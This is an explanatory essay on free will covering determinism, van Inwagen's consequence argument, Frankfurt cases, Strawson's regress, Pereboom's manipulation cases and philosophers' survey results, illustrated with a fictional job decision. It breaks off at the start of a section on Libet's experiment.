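# Free will, determined thought and the evidence of introspection

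## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Free will is the kind of control over decisions and actions that a person needs to be morally responsible for them, and so to deserve blame for a wrong or credit for a kindness. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether people have this control, and about whether they could have it if earlier events determine everything they do. As Timothy O'Connor and Christopher Franklin recount in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), the Stoics believed that prior causes determine every human choice. The Stoic Chrysippus argued that a choice is still up to the person when it results from her own view of the options rather than outside compulsion. Alexander of Aphrodisias, a commentator on Aristotle, held instead that a person acts freely only if she could still either act or not act, given all the factors that shape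 her choice.

Neuroscientists and psychologists have since joined the dispute, often to argue that free will is an illusion. The neuroscientist Sam Harris argues this in *Free Will* (2012). In an extract on the Simon & Schuster website, he writes that thoughts and intentions arise from background causes that we neither notice nor control, and that "Our wills are simply not of our own making." The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky reaches a similar conclusion in *Determined* (2023). According to Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will*, he relies on statistical regularities, such as the effect of early-childhood adversity on later choices, rather than on recordings of brain activity. An opinion article in Quillette (2026) draws on both men.

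These authors differ in emphasis, but the argument they have in common runs roughly as follows:

1. Every conscious thought and decision has sufficient prior causes. That is, once those causes are in place, the thought or decision has to follow.
2. If conscious thoughts and decisions have sufficient prior causes, then conscious deliberation is an illusion.
3. Free will requires deliberation that is not an illusion.
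4. Therefore, nobody has free will.

The conclusion follows only if "illusion" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3. In *Is Free Will an Illusion?*, Eddy Nahmias makes a similar point about scientific arguments against free will in general. They share a pattern: free will requires that X is not the case, science is showing that X is the case, so science is showing that we lack free will. Such an argument succeeds only if the same X makes both premises true, and scientists often don't make clear which X they mean.

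### Three meanings of "illusion"

To call deliberation an illusion is to claim that it is not what it seems to be. This could be true in at least three ways. The past might determine every thought, so that only one outcome is possible even though several seem open. Thoughts might have unconscious causes, so that an idea that seems to originate with the thinker comes from processes she knows nothing about. Or a person's conscious beliefs, desires and reasoning might play no causal part in what she does, which Nahmias calls bypassing.

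An everyday case shows how these claims differ. Deery and Nahmias (2023), in *The Experience of Free Agency*, describe a parent who is about to play soccer with her children on her day off when a colleague phones from work. She has promised the game for days, but the colleague may be struggling with an important client. Suppose she remembers the promise and declines the call. Suppose also that the state of the world a century ago, together with the laws of nature, already fixed that she would decline, and that the promise came to mind because she had glimpsed a ball by the door without consciously noticing it. Her decision then has both a deterministic history and an unconscious cause. The thought of the promise still affected her decision, since without it she would have taken the call.

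In a second version of the story, the phone is in do-not-disturb mode and rejects the call while she is still deciding. Her deliberation has no effect on what happens to the call, which would have been rejected without it. Bypassing is the claim that all human action is like this second story. Neither the deterministic past nor the unnoticed ball makes the first story more like the second. As Nahmias points out, as long as a person's beliefs and desires are among the causes of what she does, she would have acted differently with different ones, whether or not something earlier determined them.

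Bypassing therefore needs evidence of its own, and its defenders have offered two kinds, one philosophical and one experimental. The philosophical argument is that if every conscious state depends on a state of the brain, then neurons do all the causing and consciousness merely accompanies it. Nahmias replies that the same reasoning would deprive neurons of their causal role, because neurons are made of quarks, and that birds are made of quarks too, yet their wings still play a part in flight. The experimental evidence is meant to support what Nahmias, in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will*, calls "modular epiphenomenalism", the thesis that the brain processes behind conscious intentions are distinct from those that produce action, and that they arise too late or in the wrong place to affect it.

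<!-- Copy-edit for the sentence above: its S8 marker is malformed. It should read: As Nahmias explains in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will*, "modular epiphenomenalism" is the thesis that ... -->

Experiments can count for or against that thesis. The best-known candidate for such evidence is the readiness potential, a build-up of electrical activity in the brain that begins before people report an intention to move. Even a result that supports the thesis might show only that consciousness matters less often than we assume, which would mean that people have less free will than they think but still have some.

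The argument has a problem under each meaning of "illusion". If the word means bypassing, both compatibilists and incompatibilists accept step 3, but step 2 is false, because a thought with sufficient causes can still have effects. If it means that the past determines our thoughts, step 2 is trivially true, but step 3 assumes the point in dispute. If it means that thoughts have unconscious causes, step 2 does not follow from step 1, since one conscious thought can cause another. Step 3 would also disqualify much competent reasoning, because a mathematician who has no idea why a proof occurred to her can still check whether it works. A worry about origins remains. If the parent did not choose what came to mind, it is unclear in what sense the choice is hers.

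### Determinism, fatalism and prediction

Determinism is the thesis that the complete past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. Carl Hoefer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, explains why it matters that this thesis concerns the whole world. When a football game starts on television, a man called Ted goes to the fridge for a beer because he has seen the game is on, is a little thirsty and remembers other pleasant Saturdays. These nearby causes look more like good reasons for getting a beer than like threats to his freedom. It is far more alarming to learn that the state of the world in 1900 entails that Ted gets the beer. Much of the force of step 1 thus comes from causes outside the person and before her birth, rather than from the mere fact that decisions have causes.

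Fatalism is the idea that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. Oedipus, for example, tries to escape his fate and meets it anyway. Under determinism, by contrast, what happens later depends in part on what people do now, as Nahmias stresses in *Questioning Willusionism*, an interview with Richard Marshall. The parent who thinks deliberating is pointless because the outcome is already settled has confused the two, because her deliberation helps settle it. Sceptics about free will can accept this distinction. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2016), Harris writes that "Losing a belief in free will has not made me a fatalist".

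Determinism is also distinct from predictability, although a famous thought experiment has linked the two. In the early nineteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the entire future. No creature within the world could do this. On an idealized billiard table with a rounded obstacle, the ball's starting position and direction determine its path, but two nearly identical shots soon diverge widely, so a tiny measurement error ruins the forecast. Conversely, we can predict many things without relying on determinism. We can safely predict that most people will brush their teeth tonight, and few would regard this as a threat to their freedom.

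### The main positions

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilism is the view that it cannot. Neither view settles whether anyone has free will. Libertarians, in a sense unrelated to politics, are incompatibilists who believe that we have free will and therefore that determinism is false. Free will sceptics believe that nobody has the control needed to deserve blame or praise. Some of them argue from the truth of determinism, but most now argue that we would lack free will whether or not determinism is true. In a survey of almost 1,000 philosophy faculty that Nahmias cites, 59% called themselves compatibilists, 14% libertarians and 12% deniers of free will. These figures are weak evidence about which view is correct, but they show that scientists cannot assume philosophers agree on incompatibilism.

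Some of the disagreement is about what free will would have to be. The neuroscientist Read Montague, for example, defines it as choice independent of anything resembling a physical process. Few philosophers would accept this definition. Nahmias compares free will to language and reasoning, which Descartes thought no mechanism could explain. When cognitive scientists began to explain both, they concluded that Descartes was wrong about these abilities, not that people lack them.

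The more important division among philosophers is between two accounts of control, which Michael McKenna and Justin Coates lay out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004). Leeway freedom is the ability to do otherwise than one does. On this account, more than one future is open to the agent, and determinism is a threat because the actual past and the laws of nature would allow only one. Source freedom is being the origin of one's own action, as a person is the origin of picking up a cup but not of her heartbeat. Determinism threatens this freedom because, if it is true, conditions sufficient for every action were in place before the agent was born, so she cannot be its ultimate source.

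Some compatibilists argue, contrary to the consequence argument, that a person can have the relevant ability to do otherwise in a deterministic world. Others hold that freedom doesn't require this ability and locate control in how an action comes about, for instance in the person's capacity to respond to reasons. They must then also deny that freedom requires being the ultimate source of one's actions, since determinism rules that out. Harris's complaint that we do not author our own thoughts amounts to a demand for source freedom, and it would still apply even if we could do otherwise.

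### What physics leaves open, and what chance would add

Whether determinism is true is a question for physics, and physicists have not answered it. Quantum mechanics leaves the question open, although many people assume that it refuted determinism a century ago. The theory gives only probabilities for events such as the decay of a radium atom, but its basic equation is deterministic. Chance enters if a "collapse" interrupts the process that the equation describes, as physicists long supposed happens during measurement. On the many-worlds interpretation there is no collapse, so the theory is deterministic throughout. David Bohm's 1952 version is also deterministic. It gives every particle a definite position and an exact law of motion, and its predictions match those of the standard version for non-relativistic systems, but it does not yet cover all of modern particle physics.

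Newtonian physics is also less clearly deterministic than its reputation suggests. The philosopher John Norton described a ball at rest on top of a specially shaped frictionless dome. Newton's laws allow the ball either to stay where it is or to begin sliding at any moment and in any direction, though others dispute whether the dome is a proper Newtonian system. No current theory is a final theory, and Hoefer warns that even a final theory built on chance might have a deterministic rival that fits the same observations. Neuroscience cannot settle whether determinism is true, because determinism is a claim about closed systems and a brain constantly receives influences from outside.

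Free will does not depend on the outcome, though. Suppose that the parent's choice turns on an undetermined event in her brain, so that with exactly the same past and the same reasons she might have answered the call. She now has an alternative, but it is hard to see how she has gained any control. The philosopher Derk Pereboom, a prominent sceptic, presses this objection against libertarians who trace free choices to reasons that only make them probable. If her reasons make each option about 50% likely, and nothing else has any influence, then nothing settles what she does. O'Connor and Franklin report two libertarian replies: that a person exercises control in the act of choosing and not beforehand, and that the person herself, and not only her reasons, causes the choice. Both replies may be defensible, but both add something to chance, which suggests that chance alone is not enough for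 free will.

### Introspection on both sides

Introspection is a person's direct attention to, and report of, her own current mental states. Some writers use it as evidence that we are free. The philosopher John Searle asks readers to attend to their ordinary actions and notice a sense that they could be doing something else, with all other conditions the same. C. A. Campbell reported in 1951 that he could not help believing that it lay with him which of "two genuinely open possibilities" he adopted. Harris uses introspection to argue the opposite, saying that people who look closely will find that their thoughts simply appear, without their having chosen them.

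Deery and Nahmias separate the question of what our concept of free will involves from the questions of whether free will is compatible with determinism and whether we have it. Reports of what choosing feels like may bear on the concept, since people plausibly acquire it partly from that experience. It is much less clear that they bear on whether we are free, because a decision may have causes that the person making it doesn't notice. Some theorists doubt that people experience their own agency, and suggest that the reports are judgments people form to make sense of their behavior. Surveys of what choosing feels like have so far had mixed results.

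Campbell thought that everyone must make "the introspective experiment" personally. He seems to have expected others to find what he found, but they may not. Some people describe a running inner monologue and others report little or no inner speech, and deciding may not feel the same to both groups. Such differences might mean that some people observe themselves more accurately, or have more control, than others. They might also be differences in experience alone, with decisions caused in much the same way in everyone. A further question is whether this variation supports either belief in free will or its denial. That depends on whether we should expect the variation more on one view than on the other.

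## A job decision in a deterministic world, and the compatibilist replies

Ana, a fictional laboratory technician, has two job offers and must answer both by Friday. The hospital in her home town would pay her $52,000 a year. A company in a city three hours away would pay $61,000, but living there would cost about $4,000 more, leaving her $5,000 a year better off. Last winter she promised her brother that she would stay in town and help him look after their father. She thinks about it all week, decides that the money matters more, and accepts the company's offer. Her brother blames her for breaking her word.

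Ana's world is deterministic, so its distant past and its laws of nature together determine that she will accept. Incompatibilists think this alone means she does not deserve the blame, while compatibilists think she may well deserve it.

### The consequence argument

Ana's brother would say that she could have stayed. The consequence argument is meant to prove that, in a deterministic world, he is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carl Ginet first developed it in 1966. The best-known version comes from Peter van Inwagen's *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), and *How to Make Beta Better* (Hausmann 2025) sets it out line by line.

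Van Inwagen writes N in front of a sentence to mean that the sentence is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is true. "Seven is a prime number" is an example. He also uses the logician's box, □, for "it is necessary that", and an arrow for "if ... then". Two rules govern N:

- Alpha: from □p, infer N p. Nobody has a choice about a necessary truth.
- Beta: from N p and N(p → q), infer N q. If nobody has a choice about p, or about whether q is true if p is, then nobody has a choice about q.

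Alpha is hard to doubt, and Beta is persuasive in ordinary cases. Suppose a poker player called Diamond Jim holds two pairs, while Calamity Sam draws a straight flush. Jim has no power over Sam's cards or over the rule that a straight flush beats two pairs. It seems to follow that he has no power over the fact that Sam's hand beats his.

Now let H be a complete description of the world at some moment long before there were people, let L be all the laws of nature, and let C be the truth that Ana accepts the company's offer. The argument then runs:

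1. □((H & L) → C). This follows from determinism: given that past and those laws, she has to accept.
2. □(H → (L → C)). This is the same claim, rearranged.
3. N(H → (L → C)). This follows from line 2 by Alpha.
4. N H. This is a premise: nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(L → C). This follows from lines 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. N L. This is a premise: nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
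7. N C. This follows from lines 5 and 6 by Beta.

So neither Ana nor anyone else ever had a choice about whether she would accept. C could be any truth, so if the argument works, nobody in a deterministic world has a choice about anything. The argument does not imply bypassing, which would mean that Ana's week of thinking made no difference. Her thinking may have produced the decision, but on this argument she had no choice about that either.

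### The untossed coin

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that the rules are flawed. Alpha and Beta together imply a principle called agglomeration: if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about q, then nobody has a choice about "p and q". The proof starts from the logical truth that if p, then if q, then p and q. By Alpha, nobody has a choice about that truth. Applying Beta with N p and then with N q gives N(p & q).

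Agglomeration is false. A valid rule has to hold in every possible situation, so we can set determinism aside and suppose that Ana has a fair coin in her pocket, which she could toss but doesn't. The coin does not land heads, and nobody has a choice about that, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads. The same is true of tails. But Ana does have a choice about whether the coin lands neither heads nor tails, because tossing it would make it land one way or the other. Since Alpha seems undeniable, Beta must be the invalid rule.

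According to *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022), this counterexample succeeds only on a certain interpretation of "no choice about", and only if we deny a principle called conditional excluded middle. The principle implies that either Ana's coin would have landed heads if she had tossed it, or it would have landed tails if she had tossed it. If it would have landed heads, she could have done something that would have led to heads, and it is no longer obvious that nobody had a choice about whether it landed heads.

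Van Inwagen instead changed the meaning of his operator. He now calls a truth untouchable if nobody has ever been able to do something such that, if they had done it, that truth might have been false. If Ana had tossed the coin, it might have landed heads and it might have landed tails. So neither "it does not land heads" nor "it does not land tails" is untouchable, and both premises of the counterexample are false.

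After his first rule failed, van Inwagen was less confident in the new one. Hausmann argues that he needn't be, because the revised rule follows from the standard logic of statements about what would happen if something else happened. An untouchable truth is one that would still hold if anyone did any of the things they are able to do. If the past and the laws would still be the same whatever Ana did, and together they necessitate that she accepts the job, then whatever she did, she would still accept it.

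The repair, however, requires stronger premises. They now have to mean that nobody is able to act in such a way that the past or the laws might have been different, which is a stronger claim than that nobody can reach back and alter them. As *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* also notes, Beta escapes the counterexamples on this reading, but the argument then depends on these stronger premises. Hausmann leaves open whether they are true.

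Van Inwagen (2025) defends one of them in *Ginet's Principle*. He imagines a woman who must answer "Yes" or "No" to a supremely important question, and he states the argument in terms of possible worlds, or complete ways that things could be. If a world is deterministic, no other world shares both its laws and even one of its momentary states. So a world with the same laws as Ana's, but in which she takes the hospital job, would differ from hers at every moment, including moments long before her birth.

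Van Inwagen thinks our abilities do not extend that far, and he quotes Ginet's remark that our freedom is "the freedom to add to the given past". He assumes that any world that might have been actual, had Ana used one of her abilities, must have the same laws as hers and share some of its past with hers. Under determinism, only the world in which she accepts the company's offer meets both conditions. Van Inwagen calls both assumptions substantive metaphysical theses, and says he does not expect to convince anyone who rejects the one about the past. The argument is valid, or close to it, but a compatibilist can deny a premise if accepting the conclusion looks worse.

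### What "could have" means

To assess the premises we need to know what it is to be able to do something, and the phrase "could have" is an unreliable guide. *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (van Inwagen, 2025) gives the example "You could have ended my career". A politician who says this to a careless aide after a press conference means that the aide nearly did end it. If he says it to an enemy who passed up a chance for revenge, he means that the enemy had the power to end it. Ana's brother is likewise talking about what was in her power.

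Hobbes, Hume and, in the twentieth century, A. J. Ayer explained this power in a way that fits with determinism. On their account, to say that Ana could have taken the hospital job is to say that she would have taken it if she had chosen to. She would have, because the offer was open until Friday and one email would have been enough to accept it. But she would not have got a university job that went to another candidate on Monday, however much she wanted it. This account, which philosophers call the conditional analysis, separates the options that depended on Ana from those that did not. The distinction is compatible with determinism, because determinism is a claim about what follows from the actual past, and a different choice could have followed from a different past.

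The conditional analysis gives the wrong answer when someone cannot make the choice in the first place. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond-haired dog. Her father, who doesn't know this, brings home a blond Labrador and a black one and tells her to pick whichever she likes. She happily picks up the black one. If she had wanted to pick up the blond one, she would have done so, and the conditional analysis implies that she could have. But she couldn't have picked it up, because she was incapable of wanting to.

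The same objection applies to Ana. If she had a phobia of hospitals so severe that she could not even form the wish to work in one, it would still be true that she would have taken the hospital job if she had chosen to. The analysis would thus give the same result for her as for the healthy Ana, although she would have had no real option.

This objection refutes the simple analysis, but it doesn't show that determinism takes our abilities away. Compatibilists still have to answer the incompatibilist who says that the healthy Ana is in the same position, because her past ruled out her choosing the hospital just as surely as a phobia would have.

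Kadri Vihvelin, Michael Smith and Michael Fara have tried to explain the difference. They treat an ability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that never breaks, and look at what underlies it in the person. To apply this to Ana, we keep her psychology as it is, let it work unimpaired, and vary her circumstances. The hospital might offer a little more, her father might get worse, or her brother might call on Thursday night. In many of these situations the healthy Ana takes the hospital job, while the phobic Ana turns it down in all of them.

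This is a real difference between the two women, but it is debatable whether it amounts to an ability to do otherwise on that Friday. Every situation in which Ana chooses the hospital differs in some way from the actual one. Daniel Dennett complains that incompatibilists assume a free person could do otherwise in exactly the same circumstances. Van Inwagen denies this, saying that they assume only that a responsible person was able to do otherwise, and that the claim about identical circumstances is their conclusion. The case for that conclusion then rests on the consequence argument and its premises.

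### Acting so that a law would have been broken

David Lewis attacked the premise about the laws. Suppose that Ana was able to take the hospital job, even though her world is deterministic. If she had taken it, either the whole past would have been different or some actual law of nature would not have held. Lewis thought that a law would not have held, which sounds as if he credits Ana with supernatural powers. In a 1981 paper he explained why he does not, by separating two claims:

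- Ana is able to break a law of nature. That is, she could do something that would itself violate a law, or would cause a violation, such as throwing a stone faster than light.
- Ana is able to do something such that, if she did it, a law would have been broken.

Lewis rejected the claim that she can break a law but accepted the milder claim. He would say that if she had chosen the hospital, history would have been the same until shortly before her decision. Then some small event, perhaps in her brain, would have violated the actual laws. Her decision would not have caused that event, because the event would have come first.

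The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point with a more familiar example. Someone might say that if he were dancing on the French Riviera right now, he would be a lot richer than he is. He means that he would have needed the money to get there, not that dancing there would make him rich. Some compatibilists have used the same distinction against the premise about the past. They argue that if Ana had chosen differently, the past would have been different, but she would not have changed it.

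Lewis replies that the premise "nobody has a choice about the laws" is ambiguous. If it means that nobody can violate a law, he accepts it, but then the conclusion about Ana doesn't follow. If it means that nobody can act in such a way that a law would have been broken, the conclusion follows, but Lewis has no reason to accept the premise. Van Inwagen's repair doesn't help, because calling the laws untouchable commits him to the second reading, which simply denies Lewis's view.

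Lewis thought of laws as the best summary of the patterns in what actually happens, and this view weakens his position. Beebee argues in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited* that Lewis is right that acting freely in a deterministic world does not require the ability to perform miracles, but that his view of laws gives him no way to rule out that we have this ability too. She thinks a broadly conditional account of abilities would solve the problem. Incompatibilists tend to reject such accounts, so the dispute about laws leads back to the dispute about "could have".

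Michael Slote questions Beta rather than the premises. He argues that when we call something unavoidable for a person, we normally mean that it comes about through factors that have nothing to do with her. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon and the laws of nature are unavoidable for Ana in this sense. Her acceptance of the job is not, because it came about through her own thinking, so we cannot infer its unavoidability from theirs. An incompatibilist will reply that what matters is whether she could have prevented the outcome, not whether her thinking helped produce it. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that responsibility depends on having alternatives.

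### Frankfurt's idle intervener

Before Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), almost everyone assumed that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have acted differently. Frankfurt called this the principle of alternate possibilities and argued that it is false.

Frankfurt began with a case in which a man called Jones decides to do something, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his own decision and acts purely from fear, he is not responsible. But if he acts only for his original reasons, even though the threat would have been enough to move him, he seems just as responsible as he would have been without the threat. Frankfurt concluded that coercion excuses people when it is the reason they act, not merely because it closes off their alternatives.

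One could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty, so Frankfurt introduced a more powerful figure named Black. In Ana's case, Black is a recruiter determined to have her join the company. He has secretly placed a device in her brain that will make her decide on the company if she is about to decide on the hospital. Black would prefer not to use the device, and he doesn't have to, because Ana chooses the company for the money, as before.

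She could not have decided otherwise, but everything happened just as it would have without Black, and her brother's complaint seems as fair as ever. In Frankfurt's own version, Jones's lack of an alternative "played no role at all in leading him to act", so it would be unreasonable to excuse him because of it.

Critics have focused on how the device could work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) explains that the device seems to need a prior sign of what Ana will decide, which leads to a dilemma. Suppose that on Thursday evening a pattern of brain activity indicates that she is leaning toward the company. If the pattern guarantees her decision, a prior cause has settled the matter, and an incompatibilist will not agree that she is responsible. If the pattern doesn't guarantee it, she might still choose the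 hospital at the last moment, so she has an alternative. Either way, the example fails to show a responsible person without alternatives.

Derk Pereboom answers with a story about a man who cheats on his taxes, which can be adapted to Ana. Suppose she could choose the hospital only if the thought of her father first struck her with a certain force. Nothing determines whether it will, and even if it did, she might still choose the company without Black's device. The device would react to the thought by immediately making her choose the company. The thought never strikes her that strongly, and she chooses the company on her own. No earlier sign guaranteed this, since the thought could have come at any moment. Even so, she could not have decided on the hospital, because the thought she needed would have triggered the device.

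Alfred Mele and David Robb remove the sign altogether. In their version, a process in the brain will produce the decision at a set moment unless the person makes the same decision herself then. Critics reply that if every other path in her brain is closed, this hardly differs from determining what she does.

Ana still has some alternatives in all of these stories. The thought of her father could have struck her, and then she would not have chosen the company on her own. John Martin Fischer calls these leftovers "flickers of freedom" and doubts that they could make her responsible, because in the alternative where Black steps in, something happens to Ana without her deciding anything.

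Van Inwagen still holds that a person is responsible only if, on some occasion, she was able to act otherwise. He argues that if Ana ought to take the hospital job, then "You ought to take the hospital job" is the right advice when she asks which job she ought to take. But it can be the right advice only if she is able to take that job. With Black's device in her head she isn't, so it is false that she ought to have taken it. And if there is nothing she should have done and didn't, it is hard to see what she is to blame for. The idea that advice must be possible to follow therefore conflicts with the idea that a device which never did anything cannot affect a person's guilt, though both are plausible.

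Even if Frankfurt is right, compatibilism does not follow. As Fischer argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1982), an incompatibilist can accept Frankfurt's verdict. Black's device has no effect on Ana's decision, whereas in a deterministic world the past produces it. Frankfurt's example moves the debate from the options Ana had to the process that led to her choice.

### Changing the salary

Fischer and Mark Ravizza built their account of responsibility around that process. In one of their examples, Sally is learning to drive in a car with dual controls. She steers to the right, where the instructor wants to go. If she had tried to go anywhere else, he would have taken over and turned right himself. Sally could not have made the car go another way, but she did guide it to the right. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control, and distinguish it from regulative control, which is the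 power to choose among alternatives. They think responsibility requires only guidance control, and that a person has it when the part of her psychology that actually produced the action, which they call the mechanism, is responsive to reasons.

We can test Ana's decision for this by changing a single figure. Suppose the company had offered $57,000 instead of $61,000. After the extra $4,000 in living costs, she would have been only $1,000 a year better off. Early in the week she had decided not to break her promise for less than $3,000 a year, so the same calculation would have led her to take the hospital job. At $80,000 she would have accepted the company's offer by Tuesday. Moral reasons count as well. If her brother had called to say that a cousin was moving in to look after their father, she might have gone for $57,000.

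None of this conflicts with determinism. If the company had sent a different letter, the past would have been different, and the same laws would have led to a different decision. Unlike Ana, a woman with a compulsion to leave town would accept the company's offer at $57,000, at $30,000 or for no pay, even if she also spent the week on sums and lists. The two women could send identical emails on Friday, but what they would have done at other salaries is evidence about the kind of process that produced each email.

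If Black's device is in place, Ana will end up at the company whatever the salary. Fischer and Ravizza therefore hold fixed the mechanism that actually operated, her ordinary deliberation, and ask what it would have led to without interference. They don't require that it would always have led her to do what she had most reason to do, since then nobody would be responsible for giving in to temptation. The person must recognize reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral reasons, but it is enough that the same mechanism could lead her to act on some good reason to do otherwise.

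If Ana had valued her promise at $6,000 a year instead of $3,000, she would have stayed. The test shows that her decision followed from her values, but not that she is responsible for those values.

### Galen Strawson's regress

Galen Strawson thinks that nobody could be responsible in this way. His Basic Argument, which he set out in a 1994 paper titled "The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility", can be put in terms of Ana's choice:

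1. Ana does what she does because of the way she is, including her character and values.
2. To be ultimately responsible for what she does, she must be ultimately responsible for the way she is, at least in the respects that led to the choice.
3. To be ultimately responsible for the way she is, she must have chosen to be that way, on the basis of values she already had.
4. She would then have to be ultimately responsible for those earlier values, which would require a still earlier choice, and so on without end.
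5. Therefore, Ana is not ultimately responsible for what she does.

Suppose Ana cares so much about $5,000 because her family was always short of money, and that at twenty she noticed this about herself, thought it over, and decided she was right to care. She made that judgment with values she had not chosen. The argument does not depend on determinism, because she would be no more responsible for her character if chance had helped form it.

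The conclusion is hard to avoid if we grant Strawson's standard. Van Inwagen quotes Strawson's definition of a free agent as someone "capable of being truly or ultimately responsible for one's actions" as an example of how philosophers have come to mean different things by "free will". Compatibilists therefore question the standard itself, particularly the claim that Ana must be responsible for her character before she can be responsible for her actions.

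Dennett replies with a parody, arguing that there cannot have been any mammals, because every mammal has a mammal for a mother and there have been only finitely many mammals. This fails because mammals emerged gradually from non-mammals, with no first mammal. Dennett thinks that responsible people likewise develop by degrees, from infants who are not responsible for anything. The parody shows that a regress of this form proves nothing about properties that come in degrees, but it does not show that the responsibility Strawson has in mind is such a property.

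Strawson means the kind of responsibility that could make it just to punish some people with eternal torment in hell and reward others with eternal bliss. We can agree that nobody has it and still think that Ana owes her brother an apology and that he is right to resent what she did. The disagreement is about whether she deserves his resentment only if she is responsible in Strawson's sense. The Basic Argument does not settle this, because it assumes that sense of responsibility from the start.

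### Pereboom's four cases

Pereboom's manipulation argument does not start from a definition of responsibility. It starts from a case where almost everyone would agree that a person is not to blame. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001) he describes four versions of a man called Plum, who commits a murder for selfish reasons. In every version Plum meets the main compatibilist conditions. His reasoning is responsive to reasons, for instance, and he has no wish to be moved by desires other than the ones he acts on. Here are the four cases with Ana in Plum's place:

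- Neuroscientists control Ana's brain by radio, moment by moment. They make her reason selfishly about the two jobs, and she takes the one at the company.
- Neuroscientists programmed Ana at the beginning of her life to reason selfishly much of the time, and as a result she does so this week.
- Ana's family and community trained her strictly to put herself first, at an age when she could do nothing to resist.
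- Ana grew up in the ordinary way, in a deterministic world whose past and laws ensure that she reasons selfishly this week.

Ana does not seem responsible when scientists control her by radio. It also does not seem to matter whether they intervene during the week or do it all in advance, or whether they use electronics or a strict upbringing. Strict training seems to be just one of many ways that outside causes can shape a person. If there is no relevant difference between any two neighboring cases, the ordinary Ana is not responsible either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for her not being responsible is that factors beyond her control determine her decision in all four cases.

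Compatibilists can look for a difference between the cases, most obviously in the one where scientists control Ana by radio. If the scientists want her to join the company, she will take that job even at $57,000, so her decision is not responsive to reasons. Pereboom can specify that the scientists make her reasoning respond to the salary. But the more closely it does so, the more she resembles an ordinary person deciding for herself, and the less certain it is that she is blameless. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism behind a decision be the person's own, and that she have come to see herself as a fair target of praise and blame for what it produces. A mechanism that scientists installed might fail this condition. A difference between strict training and an ordinary upbringing is much harder to find.

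Mele has suggested that the manipulation, not determinism, explains our judgment. Suppose the scientists' equipment works only 99% of the time, and whether it works is a matter of chance. Their control over Ana is no longer deterministic, yet she still seems blameless when the equipment works. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks determinism is the only threat to responsibility. It is less effective against Pereboom, who believes we would also lack free will in an indeterministic world.

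Michael McKenna accepts that the cases are alike but reasons in the opposite direction. He starts with the ordinary Ana, who weighed the money against her promise and knew what she was doing. Unless we assume incompatibilism, it is at least an open question whether she is responsible. If nothing relevant changes from one case to the next, it is also an open question in the other cases, including the one with the radio.

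Which direction is more convincing depends on which judgment we trust more. Most people are surer that the radio-controlled Ana is blameless than they are of anything about ordinary people in a deterministic world, and this favors Pereboom. However, some of that confidence may come from the thought that other people are using Ana for their own purposes, which doesn't happen in the ordinary case. McKenna's reply therefore prevents this argument from refuting compatibilism, but a compatibilist who relies on it has to accept that a person whom scientists designed to be selfish might deserve blame for that selfishness.

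### Sceptics and the profession today

Sapolsky argues from science rather than from thought experiments. Rome (2025), in *Do We Have Free Will?*, a review of *Determined*, quotes his claim that whatever we do happens "because of the determinism that came just before", which earlier determinism caused in turn, and so on all the way back. This vividly illustrates that Ana did not create her own values. But to show that she is blameless, Sapolsky also needs the premise that responsibility requires a break somewhere in the chain of causes, which compatibilists deny. Rome contrasts his book with *Free Agents* (2023), by the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, who also draws on the latest science but reaches the opposite conclusion.

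The philosopher Gregg Caruso holds a position close to Pereboom's, which he calls hard incompatibilism, that we lack free will whether or not determinism is true. His book *How to Live Well Without Free Will* (2026) is about what remains if he is right. According to the physicist Sean Carroll, who interviewed him in *Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will* (Carroll, 2026), Caruso believes that people make choices, and that love and friendship do not depend on free will. He does not object to enforcing the law, but he rejects the idea that people deserve punishment for doing bad things. On a view like this, Ana's brother could still tell her that she let him down and ask her to come home at weekends, but he would be wrong to think that she deserves to suffer for what she did. Carroll concluded that he and Caruso differ more about terminology than about substance. That may be true of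 their views on choice, but whether anyone deserves to suffer is a substantive question.

Most professional philosophers are not sceptics about free will. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, reports the answers of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world to questions on 100 topics. The survey's results page lists 1,758 respondents to the question about free will, of whom 59% accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, 19% libertarianism and 11% the view that there is no free will, while about 5% were undecided.

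The 2020 survey covered a wider group than the 2009 one, but the results page also gives a comparison over time, in which compatibilism gained about four percentage points, libertarianism lost about one, and the denial of free will lost about two. These changes are small, and the survey took place before Sapolsky's and Caruso's books came out. The survey also counts very different views as compatibilism. A philosopher who thinks that Ana could have taken the hospital job and one who thinks that she couldn't but is to blame anyway would have given the same answer.

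## Libet's finger-movement experiment and its reinterpretation

Ana had a week to decide, and people can argue about whether she is to blame without knowing the second in which her brain settled the matter. But the best-known scientific argument against free will depends on this kind of timing. In the early 1980s the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet tried to measure whether people become aware of an intention to move before or after their brains begin to prepare the movement. He found that the awareness came about a third of a second after the preparation began. Many scientists have since concluded that the brain makes the decision and the person finds out afterwards.

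### A flick of the wrist

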